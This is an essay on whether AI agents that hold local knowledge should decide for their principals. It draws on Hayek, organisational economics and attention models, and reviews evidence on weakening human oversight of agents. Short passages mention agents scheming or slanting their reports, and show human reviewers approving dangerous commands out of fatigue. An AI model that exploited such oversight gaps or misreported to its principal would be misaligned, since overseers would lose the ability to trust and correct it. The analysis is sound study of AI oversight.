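# Local knowledge as a reason to delegate decisions to AI agents

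## What the question is and which costs a perfect link removes

Mission command is a way of directing an army in which commanders tell subordinates the purpose of an operation and let them decide how to carry it out. It goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose officers called it *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics". There are two separate reasons for it. The first is that orders and reports may arrive late or not at all, so a subordinate who waits for instructions may wait too long. The second is that the subordinate can see the ground directly, while the commander has to rely on reports.

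*Mission Command* (2019), the manual of current U.S. Army doctrine, quotes a 1905 field regulation that gives both reasons for delegating. The regulation warns officers against detailed instructions when orders take a long time to arrive, or when the person writing them cannot foresee the circumstances the recipient will meet. The manual itself relies mostly on the second reason. It traces the Prussian reforms to the realisation that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. It adds that no one person is ever informed enough to make every important decision in combat, or able to keep up with the number of them.

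Elsewhere, limits on communication are a larger part of the reason to delegate. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that General Charles Q. Brown Jr., as chief of staff of the U.S. Air Force, wanted leaders to learn mission command for a future conflict in which units might be cut off from their headquarters. The doctrine publication Brown was promoting also says that the last few decades had brought centralisation at all levels, despite what older doctrine recommended. That fits the suspicion that headquarters take decisions back once their communications are good enough, though the publication attributes the change to the operating environment in general. *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) goes further and calls mission command a legacy of an age of poor communications. Yet its list of conditions that favour delegation has separate entries for constraints on communication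 and for a large quantity of relevant information that existing channels do not capture, so an army could fix the first problem and still have the second.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a file system or a booking site, to take actions over many steps on someone's behalf. In an example from *AI Agents are not ready*, a traveller asks for a flight home that lands before a daughter's recital and leaves the rest to the software. The traveller is the principal, the person or organisation whose task it is and whose aims should govern it. The term comes from law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) starts from the common-law definition, in which the principal agrees to the agent's role and keeps a right of control over the agent. An AI agent on a company's servers can usually reach its principal in well under a second, so delay is already nearly eliminated. Suppose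 the two had a perfect link, one that carries any message at once, without loss and at no cost. How much of the case for letting the agent decide would be left?

In a hypothetical case, a firm gives an AI agent the job of moving its billing system to new software. The agent reads 500,000 tokens of code, logs and customer records. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word, so 500,000 tokens of ordinary prose would be about 375,000 words. If the material doesn't fit in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can consider at once, the agent has to work through it in portions and keep notes. The agent makes 400 choices, such as how to round the charge for part of a month, which of two addresses to keep for the same customer, and what to do with invoices opened years ago and never closed. Most of these choices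 are routine. But the old code also gives one customer a discount that no document explains. The agent can copy the discount into the new system, drop it, or stop and ask. By now it has seen more of the billing system than its principal has, and perhaps more than anyone at the firm has seen in years.

### Hayek and the person on the spot

The best-known argument for leaving decisions to whoever sees the particulars comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) distinguished scientific knowledge, or knowledge of general rules, from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Examples include knowing that a machine is partly idle or that surplus stock is available when deliveries stop. Another is the knowledge of a shipper who makes a living from the half-empty voyages of tramp steamers. Hayek thought such knowledge was as useful to society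 as knowledge of a better technique, and that practically everyone has some that nobody else has. Local knowledge is this knowledge of the particular circumstances of a case, held by whoever is dealing with it.

He argues that economic problems arise only because things change, and that adjusting to a change depends on particulars, such as who has spare stock this week. A central planner would receive those particulars as statistics, which lump together items that differ in location, quality and other respects, even though one of those differences may determine the right decision. He concludes that the planner has to find some way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who can use what he knows promptly.

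Hayek also says that the man on the spot cannot decide from his immediate surroundings alone, because his decision has to fit into a wider pattern that he does not see. In a market, prices give him much of the information he needs about that pattern. When tin becomes scarce, the higher price leads a manufacturer to use less of it, and he does not need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

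People who cite the essay in favour of delegation tend to leave out two details. Hayek says that others can benefit from a person's local knowledge only if the decisions that depend on it are left to that person "or are made with his active coöperation", and a principal who consults the agent before deciding would satisfy the second condition. He also asks whether it is easier to put the scattered knowledge at the disposal of a central authority or to give the individuals who hold it the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. He thought the answer was obvious for a whole economy, but the comparison does not favour either side in advance.

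And he was writing about a whole economy. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) recounts, the essay belongs to the socialist calculation debate, a dispute over whether central planners could allocate resources rationally without market prices. Hayek's claim was that no single mind could ever possess the relevant knowledge of an entire society. A billing system is not a society, and the step from one to the other needs its own argument, for several reasons:

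- Hayek's knowledge lies scattered among millions of people in fragments that often contradict each other. In the billing case one agent has gathered most of it in one place.
- The shipper carried his knowledge in his head. Nearly everything the agent has read sits in files that anyone with access can copy.
- Hayek's individuals pursue ends whose importance only they know. The agent should be pursuing the firm's ends, and on those the firm is the better authority.
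- No price tells the agent how much the discounted customer matters to the rest of the business.

The first two points make the knowledge seem easier to move to the principal. The last two suggest that the agent lacks things that Hayek's man on the spot either had or could learn from the market. The remark about statistics carries over best, since a one-page summary of 400 choices also has to group unlike things together. Anyone applying Hayek's argument to a single principal and a single agent therefore has to show that the knowledge cannot usefully reach the principal even when it is all in one place and mostly written down.

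One way to try is to say that the important part is not written down. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in the 1960s that we can know more than we can tell. Most people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd of thousands but cannot say how. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that its holder uses but cannot fully put into words. Kiesling, in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, borrows the example of riding a bicycle, which most people manage without understanding the physics of balance. She reads Hayek's argument as about the limits of minds, in particular that nobody has access to anyone else's, so she denies that faster computers answer it. She also says that he fully developed the part about inarticulate knowledge only later, in the 1960s.

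Local and tacit knowledge overlap but are not the same. The fact that a shed holds forty spare pallets is local knowledge, but a text message can convey it completely. Recognising a face is a tacit skill, but it works in any place. Almost all of the agent's knowledge of the billing system is local. Much less of it is obviously tacit, though some may be. For example, if the agent judges that the discount looks deliberate, that judgement comes from a trained model, and the reasons the agent gives may not include everything that produced it.

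### Five costs of passing knowledge up

When a principal decides on something an agent has seen, there are five costs: sending the knowledge, putting it into words, absorbing it (reading, understanding and weighing it well enough to decide), answering in time, and trusting the report. Military writers often treat several of these as one, understandably, because a commander who depended on couriers faced them all at once.

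A perfect link removes the cost of sending. The agent can forward all 500,000 tokens as soon as it has read them, with nothing lost on the way.

A perfect link does not remove the work of putting knowledge into words, because it carries only the messages that somebody has composed. In the billing case this takes little effort, since code and logs are already text. It would take more for an agent whose useful knowledge lay in a feel for which anomalies matter. It also takes more when the principal asks for something shorter than the full record, because the agent then has to choose what to leave out.

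The second reason for mission command mostly concerns absorption. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) separate this from transmission in a formal model, where Hayek's problem, that local knowledge cannot be transferred, is one obstacle to central control and limited human processing capacity is another. Even if a medium-sized business could transmit everything relevant to one decision-maker, they write, no human brain could consider and analyse it all. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff whom the U.S. Army manual credits with promoting *Auftragstaktik*, had made the related complaint that commanders who keep intervening multiply their own tasks until they can no longer do them all.

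Better links may even make absorption worse. Lythgoe (2020), in *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, says that efforts to push awareness of the battlefield up the chain of command have largely failed, and that the technology created "enormous information appetites" which junior commanders then had to satisfy. This is an officer's reading of military history, and he offers no measurements. Hill and Niemi, by contrast, expect sensors and networks to sometimes give senior commanders a better view than the one at the front. They want decisions to go to whoever understands the situation best, even if that is a staff officer far from the fighting. But they too distinguish knowing the current facts from understanding why they are so and what to do about them, and they do not think technology makes such understanding more common. Neither article gives a reason to expect that a principal will understand the discount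 just from receiving the agent's 500,000 tokens.

The cost of answering in time splits in two. Write the delay between the agent's question and the principal's answer as

*T* = *u* + *w* + *a* + *c* + *d*

where *u* is the time the question takes to travel up, *w* the time it waits for the principal's attention, *a* the time the principal needs to absorb it, *c* the time needed to choose, and *d* the time the answer takes to travel back down. A perfect link sets *u* and *d* to zero and leaves the other three where they were. With a courier on horseback, *u* and *d* could be most of the total. With an agent that messages a sleeping manager at two in the morning, they are almost none of it. The wait also grows with the number of questions, so an agent that sent up all 400 choices would mostly be queuing behind itself. How much the delay matters depends on the work. If the agent can get on with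 the invoices while the question about the discount sits unanswered, little is lost, whereas a choice on which fifty later ones depend holds everything up.

Finally, a lossless channel does not solve the problem of trust, because it delivers false reports as accurately as true ones. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that handing work to agents built on language models produces what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party knows more than the other and their goals differ. Its case study is scheming, where an agent secretly pursues goals of its own. But an agent might also report in good faith that the discount is left over from an old promotion, and be wrong. The principal can check the report against the code and the records, but then has to absorb that information after all, which takes much of the effort the short report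 was meant to save.

A perfect link removes the first cost and the transmission time in the fourth. In the billing case, the cost of putting things into words is also small, so the main costs left are the principal's limited attention, the wait for it, and uncertainty about whether to believe the agent's reports.

### Four positions

People who agree on these costs still disagree about who should decide. One view is that the agent should, because it has already absorbed the local particulars and can act on them at once. This applies Hayek's argument about markets to machines. The opposite view, that decisions can move to the centre, draws on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument that AI can both turn local knowledge into data that can be transmitted and process far more of it than a person can. A third view treats the agent's private knowledge as a reason to limit its authority. It draws on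 economic theory, summarised in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), that delegation saves the principal's attention but becomes risky when aims diverge and behaviour is costly to monitor. The fourth view starts from what the human knows and the agent does not. In Kiesling's version, *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* (2026), AI agents move the knowledge problem into the relationship between principal and agent, because people often cannot say fully what they want until they have seen a result they did not want.

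## The case for letting the agent that sees the particulars decide

Anyone who wants the billing agent to make its own decisions has to explain why it shouldn't send them all to the manager, given that sending them takes no effort. Economists had worked out much of an answer for human firms by the early 1990s. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, applied Hayek's argument about whole economies to a single company, where a chief executive could in principle make every decision.

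### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

Jensen and Meckling classify knowledge by the cost of passing it on. It ranges from general knowledge, such as a market price, which costs little to transfer, to specific knowledge, such as the quirks of one machine, which costs a lot. They count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so buying a physics book does not transfer the physics to the buyer. By that definition, the billing records are costly to transfer even over a perfect link.

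A decision right is the right to choose an action and take it. A firm can bring decision rights and knowledge together by moving either one to whoever holds the other. Jensen and Meckling remark that designers of management information systems had put a lot of work into moving knowledge, while economists and managers had given relatively little attention to moving rights. Which is better depends on what each would cost the firm in the particular case.

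Jensen and Meckling argue that it is usually only after a decision has gone wrong that people can identify the fact that would have prevented it, often a single one that would have been easy to send. A manager might object that the unexplained discount probably depends on one or two facts, which the agent could send in a minute, but someone has to know beforehand that those facts will matter. Otherwise the agent has to send them within a much larger body of knowledge, most of which nobody will ever use, and the firm has to count the effort of transferring all of it. Suppose the discount settled a legal dispute, and the only trace is one line in an old support log. If the agent can pick out that line, it can easily send it, but then the firm is already relying on the agent's judgement about what matters.

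Moving a decision down the firm can also cause losses, because the person who receives it may want something different from what the firm wants. Jensen and Meckling picture a decision right moving step by step from the chief executive's office towards the relevant knowledge. As it moves, the losses from poor information fall and the losses from divergent aims rise. The second kind includes the cost of monitoring and incentives, as well as the damage they fail to prevent. If *x* is the distance from the top, *I*(*x*) the first kind of loss and *A*(*x*) the second, the best place for the decision minimises *I*(*x*) + *A*(*x*). At that point, a small move further down would reduce the first loss by as much as it increased the second. The firm still makes some bad decisions there, for both reasons, so a bad decision by an agent does not by itself show that the agent had too much discretion (the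 range of choices it may make without asking).

*Specific Knowledge*, Masschelein's chapter in an accounting textbook, gives a numerical example in which a firm can lose the same amount through its departments' divergent aims or through ignorance at the top. A computer maker earns 730 if its production department invests in a new finish and its sales department invests in better shop lighting, and 600 if neither invests. Each department does better for itself by not investing, whatever the other does, so a firm that leaves the choice to them earns 600, which is 130 less than it could. Top management wants the 730 but lacks the departments' knowledge of costs and demand, and it fears a bad case in which making both investments would bring in only 390. If it forgoes both investments to avoid that risk, the firm again earns 600.

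Markets help put decisions in the hands of people with the relevant knowledge, partly by letting people sell decision rights. Whoever knows best how to use a machine will tend to pay most for it, and then bears the consequences of using it badly. Jensen and Meckling point out that firms mostly can't rely on this, because an employee who runs a machine may not sell it and keep the money. Management therefore has to decide who gets each decision right and add controls of its own. The same applies to an AI agent, which can't sell its decision rights and keep the money either.

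Fixed rules are one such control, though Jensen and Meckling think they are crude. A rule-maker who lacks local knowledge will forbid good choices along with bad ones, so rules work best against acts the firm almost never wants, such as theft. In the billing case, a rule against deleting customer records without a backup does almost no harm, but a rule against copying any undocumented discount might lose the firm a customer.

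Technology can shift decisions toward headquarters or toward local managers. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used computers to collect detailed information from its shops and send back instructions, sometimes hour by hour. J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its local store managers, who then used their knowledge of local tastes to do much of the purchasing that headquarters had done before. Jensen and Meckling conclude that the effect depends on whose knowledge becomes easier to transfer.

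This helps the case for delegating to AI agents, for a reason that did not apply to J.C. Penney. A perfect link carries messages both ways, but the agent absorbs them faster than the manager does. The agent can read the firm's contracts, price lists and policies in minutes, whereas the manager would need weeks to read what the agent has read. So as long as the firm's own knowledge is written down, giving it to the agent is faster than teaching the manager what the agent knows.

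Delegation can give people a reason to gather local knowledge, but this argument for it is weaker for AI agents. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a café manager who has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes if she owns the shop and its ovens. The billing agent reads the logs as part of its task, whether or not it has a stake in the outcome. The case for giving it discretion therefore has to rest on the knowledge it has already gathered.

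### Simon on attention

Jensen and Meckling take the idea of limited mental capacity from Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon (1971) applied the idea to information, which uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he says that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

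Simon's example of the mistake is close to the perfect link. A foreign office's teletypes fell behind with incoming dispatches whenever a lot was happening in the world, so it replaced them with much faster line printers. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's observation that apparently nobody had asked whether the people receiving the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could process the larger volume.

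Simon's design principle was that a computer or a new department reduces the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it gives out. *Information and Attention* quotes his main design question, which is how much information the new unit will allow the rest of the organisation not to see. An agent that reads the billing records and then asks 400 questions, each with its evidence attached, could leave the manager with more to read than before. It would pass Simon's test if it settled 390 of them itself and asked only about the other ten.

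But so would an agent that wrote a good short summary and left every decision with the manager. Simon's principle supports condensing information, and delegation is only one way to do that. A remark by the political scientist Karl Deutsch, one of Simon's discussants, gives some reason to think a summary saves less attention than it appears to. Deutsch described attention as a series of operations: noticing that something doesn't fit, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying the response out and learning from the result. A summary mostly shortens the early ones, so the manager still has to work out what the discount means and what to do about it.

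The load grows with the number of agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the idea of a manager's span of control, the limit on how much authority one person can exercise, and argues that anyone designing human oversight needs to know how many agents one expert can supervise before tiredness and mistakes become a problem. In the setting of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), several agents' requests for clarification compete for one person's attention, and the burden of interrupting that person is counted separately from the burdens of answering and waiting. If the billing manager had twenty such projects running, they would produce 8,000 choices, and the manager would have no extra time to make them.

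### A model of a human with limited absorption

A small model illustrates how limited attention and divergent aims trade off. Its numbers are not measurements of any real agent or manager. The set-up is standard in economics, and *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) traces it to work by Bengt Holmström and by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in the 1980s. The limit on what the human can absorb is an addition to that set-up.

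Suppose the right choice in some case is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely before anyone looks at the case. Whoever decides picks a number *d*, and the principal's loss is the squared error (*d* − θ)². The agent has seen the case and knows θ, but it prefers a choice that is higher by *b*. The agent's bias, *b*, is the distance between the choice it prefers and the one the principal would prefer with the same knowledge. An agent with full discretion picks θ + *b*, so the loss is *b*² every time.

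The human knows nothing about the case at first, and the best guess is then the midpoint, ½. The expected loss is the average of (½ − θ)² over the whole range, which is 1/12. Now suppose the human can absorb one bit about the case, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The most useful question is whether θ lies in the upper or the lower half. The human then picks the midpoint of the correct half, and since the range of possible error is half as wide, the expected squared error falls to a quarter, or 1/48. Each further bit halves the range again. After *n* bits the human has narrowed θ down to an interval of width 1/2ⁿ, and the expected loss is

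1/(12·4ⁿ)

Delegation wins when *b*² is smaller than this, that is, when *b* is below 1/(√12·2ⁿ).

| Bits the human absorbs (*n*) | Human's expected loss | Delegation wins if *b* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0833 | 0.289 |
| 1 | 0.0208 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.036 |

*n* can be only two or three bits because it counts only bits that narrow down the right choice, and most of what a person reads in a log file does not do that. The total a person processes is much larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that puts conscious reasoning as low as 60 bits per second, which would still be thousands of bits in a few minutes. A manager could read for an hour and still have *n* = 0 if the line about the legal settlement was on a page the manager didn't reach.

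If the link can carry *R* useful bits before the decision is due, the human ends up with the smaller of *R* and *n*, the number of bits they can absorb. A faster link raises *R* but not *n*. For a general who depended on couriers, *R* was often the smaller number, so better communications improved central decisions. Once *R* is larger than *n*, a faster link makes no difference. Anything that raises *n*, such as a clearer report or more time to study it, weakens the case for delegation, because every extra bit halves the bias that the principal should be willing to accept.

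The table also assumes that the human's attention adds nothing to the loss up to the limit. If attending to each bit adds 0.01 to the loss, the human does best to stop at two bits, for a total loss of about 0.025 (0.005 from error and 0.02 from attention). Delegation is then better for any bias below about 0.159, more than twice the table's figure for *n* = 2. A principal can therefore sensibly delegate even when a careful human would make the better decision.

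*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) reaches a similar condition using a model in which a principal can either let a better-informed agent decide or listen to the agent and then decide. The principal prefers to delegate as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the model, an agent with its own aims slants its reports, so there can be a case for delegating even when the principal reads them quickly. Keeping a veto also typically makes the principal in the model worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against having an AI agent propose and a human approve, though a model of strategic human subordinates may not describe AI agents well.

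Requiring a manager's approval may also give the manager less control than it appears to. *Behavioural feasible set* applies to AI the distinction between formal authority, the right on paper to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A manager who approves 400 proposals with no observations of their own on any of them has formal authority over them all but real authority over very few. Defenders of delegation can fairly reply that the firm has then already delegated these decisions without admitting it.

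### The billing case

If the manager spends one eight-hour day on the 400 choices, each gets 72 seconds. That might be enough time to give one useful bit of information about some of them.

On the model's scale, 0 means dropping the discount, 1 means copying it in full, and values in between mean keeping part of it. If the agent leans by 0.1 towards preserving what the old system did, its loss is 0.01. A manager with one useful bit of information would lose about 0.021 on average and should let the agent decide, but a manager with two would lose about 0.005 and should make the decision instead. The two bits might be whether the contract mentions the discount and whether the sales team still promises it. So one more fact can change who should make a single choice, provided that somebody knows which fact to look for.

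The case for delegation is stronger across all 400 choices, because delegating some of them frees the manager's attention for the rest. Suppose the manager can absorb 400 useful bits in total, 40 of the choices matter ten times as much as the other 360, and the agent's bias is 0.1 on every choice. If the manager decides everything with one bit each, the total weighted loss is about 15.8. If the agent decides everything, the loss is 7.6. If the agent takes the 360 ordinary choices and the manager studies the 40 important ones with ten bits each, the loss is about 3.6, nearly all of it from the agent's share. The best of these three arrangements therefore delegates nine choices in ten, but it depends on someone being able to tell which 40 are important before the manager has studied them.

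A firm usually has to decide how much discretion to give an agent before it knows what choices the agent will face. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a principal in this position should compare expected results over all the problems likely to come up, and can rationally delegate without preferring the agent's decision on every one. The paper also argues that a capable agent meets different problems from the ones the principal would have met, and that a somewhat misaligned agent can be worth using if it can reach better problems. For example, without the agent, nobody would be deciding what to do with the old unclosed invoices in the billing system. But an agent that reaches further can also run into problems that the firm would have been better off never facing.

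### What the argument assumes

The model assumes that the agent knows θ exactly and uses that knowledge competently, but a system that has read 500,000 tokens may not have understood them. Jensen and Meckling's point about the physics book applies to the agent as much as to the manager. If the agent also makes random errors with an average square of 0.01, its loss rises to *b*² + 0.01. It can still beat a manager who absorbs one bit if its bias is below about 0.104, but it loses to a manager who absorbs two bits straight from the records, even if it has no bias.

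An agent's competence probably varies from choice to choice. One argument that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list against their own position is that systems trained on past data can fail in rare situations, although they expect this weakness to shrink. Thousands of billing systems already handle rounding the charge for part of a month, but an undocumented discount for one customer may have no close precedent.

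Others dispute this assumption by pointing to what the human knows. An agent may understand everything it has read and still misjudge θ, because θ depends partly on what the firm wants or on something the account manager remembers but never wrote down. The model excludes this possibility because the human in it starts with no knowledge of the case.

It also treats the bias as a single number that is small and known. The principal can't use the table without knowing *b*, and a value that is right for the rounding rules may be wrong for the discount. People who see private knowledge as a reason to limit the agent's authority reject this assumption because they are thinking of agents whose alignment nobody has established.

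Finally, the argument assumes that the only alternative decider is a human. The values of *n* in the table are small because human attention is limited. Defenders of central decision-making argue that a supervising model, an AI system that reads other agents' records and decides on the principal's behalf, could replace the manager and avoid those limits. In the formula, a decider that absorbs ten useful bits about each case does better than any agent whose bias is above about 0.0003.

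## How much of an agent's work a human can take in

The argument for delegation depends heavily on the assumption that a human principal absorbs only two or three useful bits about each choice. Its defenders often say more simply that nobody could take in everything the agent has seen, however good the communication link. Whether they are right depends on which limit stops the principal: volume, if there is too much material to read; tempo, if the decision is due before the principal can answer; or comprehension, if the principal can't understand the material however long they spend on it.

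The right remedy depends on why the person can't take in the work. Suppose the billing manager can't settle what to do about the unexplained discount. If there is too much to read, a free week or a second reader will help. If the work is moving too fast, the firm can postpone the switch to the new software. If the manager can't read the old system's code, these remedies won't do much good, and the firm needs a better explanation or a different person.

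### Too much to read

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of roughly 238 words a minute. At that speed, the manager would need about 26 hours to read the agent's 375,000 words once. Code would probably take longer, since few people read it as fast as prose, though logs are repetitive and a reader can skip parts. For comparison, Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

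The agent also writes 2,250 words a minute, assuming 50 tokens a second, which is too much for nine people to read even if they did nothing else.

At 10 minutes each, the 400 decisions take another 67 hours, which brings the total with reading to 93 hours, or a little over two working weeks. So the agent could pass everything on this one project back to the manager, if the firm is willing to wait and the manager has nothing else to do. Twenty such projects would take about 1,860 hours, or roughly a working year.

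A firm could divide the reading among several people, but then none of them would have read it all. The line about the legal settlement might fall in one reader's share and the code for the discount in another's. The firm would have scattered the knowledge that one agent had gathered, which is the situation Hayek started from. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that auditors question the staff of AI companies to find out whether they understand what their agents have produced. They accept some scattering as unavoidable. They think it unreasonable to expect one named person to answer for all aspects of a piece of work, so they ask only that somebody in the group can answer for each important one.

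### Answers that come too late

A perfect link leaves the wait for the principal's attention, and that wait can grow very quickly. Suppose one manager answers questions in the order they arrive. Let *s* be the average time an answer takes and ρ the share of the manager's time that answering occupies. If questions arrive at random and answering times vary widely around their average (in the standard model, they follow an exponential distribution), the average wait before the manager starts on a question is

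*w* = *s* · ρ / (1 − ρ)

With *s* at 10 minutes, this gives:

| Share of the manager's time occupied | Questions per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 5.4 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 97% | 5.8 | 5 hours 23 minutes |

From the second-to-last row to the last, the manager gets less than half a question more per hour, but the wait more than triples. This is because questions sometimes arrive in bunches, and a manager who is nearly always busy has hardly any spare time to catch up. The figures are long-run averages, so a manager who began with an empty queue would take weeks to reach the wait in the last row, and could avoid it by occasionally working late. If every answer took exactly 10 minutes, the waits would be half as long.

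Even the shortest wait in the table is long compared with the time an agent usually works before stopping. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. An agent that waits 10 minutes for the manager and another 10 for the answer could have completed more than 25 turns of that length.

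But the billing agent can usually do other work while it waits, so the need for speed justifies delegating few of the 400 choices. It justifies delegating more if the firm has to change systems overnight, before the next bills go out, while the manager is asleep. Even then, the firm could pay someone to work that night instead of delegating the choices to the agent.

### Material that more time would not explain

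Reading something takes less time than understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when the expert on an important system leaves, the people who keep building on that person's work should have two months to show that they understand it. The proposed deadline is not based on measurements, but it is much longer than 26 hours.

Their proposal also allows for limits on what staff can understand. Staff would need to understand thoroughly how a system is designed and how its code behaves. But they would not have to explain a trained model's behaviour any further than the industry as a whole can, because no amount of study would currently let them.

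In the billing case, the obstacles to understanding are mostly more ordinary. A manager who doesn't know the old programming language can't read the rounding code, but a colleague could explain it in a few minutes. The agent's judgement that the discount was deliberate may be harder to explain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that simple-looking questions, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

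Relying on agents may also lower *n*, the number of useful bits the human can absorb. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated industrial system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they were not significantly faster. The experiments concerned people learning something new, so they are only indirect evidence about experts who supervise agents. But if the effect carries over, *n* falls as the firm delegates more. Delegation might then outperform the firm's managers partly because years of delegating have reduced how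 much they can absorb.

For now, Bodkin and colleagues expect agents to produce more work than people can oversee long before that work becomes too hard for experts to understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more, though presumably he could still understand it. A few remarks by staff at AI companies are weak support for a general claim, but there is more evidence about what people do when agents produce work faster than they can check it.

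### What people do when agents outpace them

Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, describe how engineers at OpenAI supervised Codex, the company's coding agent. Each engineer opened a few sessions, assigned tasks, checked the output and steered the agents. Most could comfortably manage three to five sessions at a time. With more than that, they forgot which session was doing what and spent their time nudging agents back on track.

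The account is informal and contains no measurements of this limit, but it is consistent with the queue formula. If each agent asked one 10-minute question an hour and kept asking while it waited for answers, three agents would take up half of an engineer's time, and the average wait would be 10 minutes. With five agents, the average wait would be 50 minutes. However, the engineers complained mainly about switching between tasks, which the formula doesn't account for.

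Their remedy was a system called Symphony, which assigns an agent to every open task on a project board and leaves the engineers to review results. Some teams merged six times as many pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, which other developers can review before merging) in the first three weeks. But the engineers could no longer correct an agent halfway through, and sometimes an agent produced something that missed the point completely. They responded by adding automated tests and better documentation, and kept live sessions for problems that were ambiguous or needed judgement. Each engineer could direct more agents because they looked at less of what each one did, so the result does not show that anyone learned to absorb more.

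Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, covers far more people but in less detail. It draws on millions of interactions, which Claude classified because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as editing a file) on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. Anthropic suggests two explanations for the drop. Approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. The first would be a limit on how much people can review, while the second might just reflect trust, and the study cannot separate them.

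In Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones, so experienced users had not simply stopped looking. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something needs correcting. But Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and some users may just have been changing a setting they found annoying. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how closely users watched the other 91% of turns.

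Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude also did the grading here. These figures are consistent with the case for delegation, but they can't show whether staff intervened less because the agent had improved.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. To find out how careful people were, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers that replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

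The testers' task was much easier than the one the volume argument describes, because the dangerous command was short and they didn't need to read half a million tokens to spot it. They apparently failed because repetition had worn down their attention, so sending a principal more questions can make them worse at answering each one. However, the testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support a product change that replaces most prompts with an automated check. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands.

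*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) examined one software company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests. By the end of that period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

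The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total volume grew, people still commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Automated reviewers covered much of the rest.

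Quality did not visibly decline. The company reversed merged changes at about the same rate as before, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He et al. caution that these measures cover short periods and miss outages, security incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain, so they rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They don't establish that the missing human reviews had little value, as a supporter of delegation might argue.

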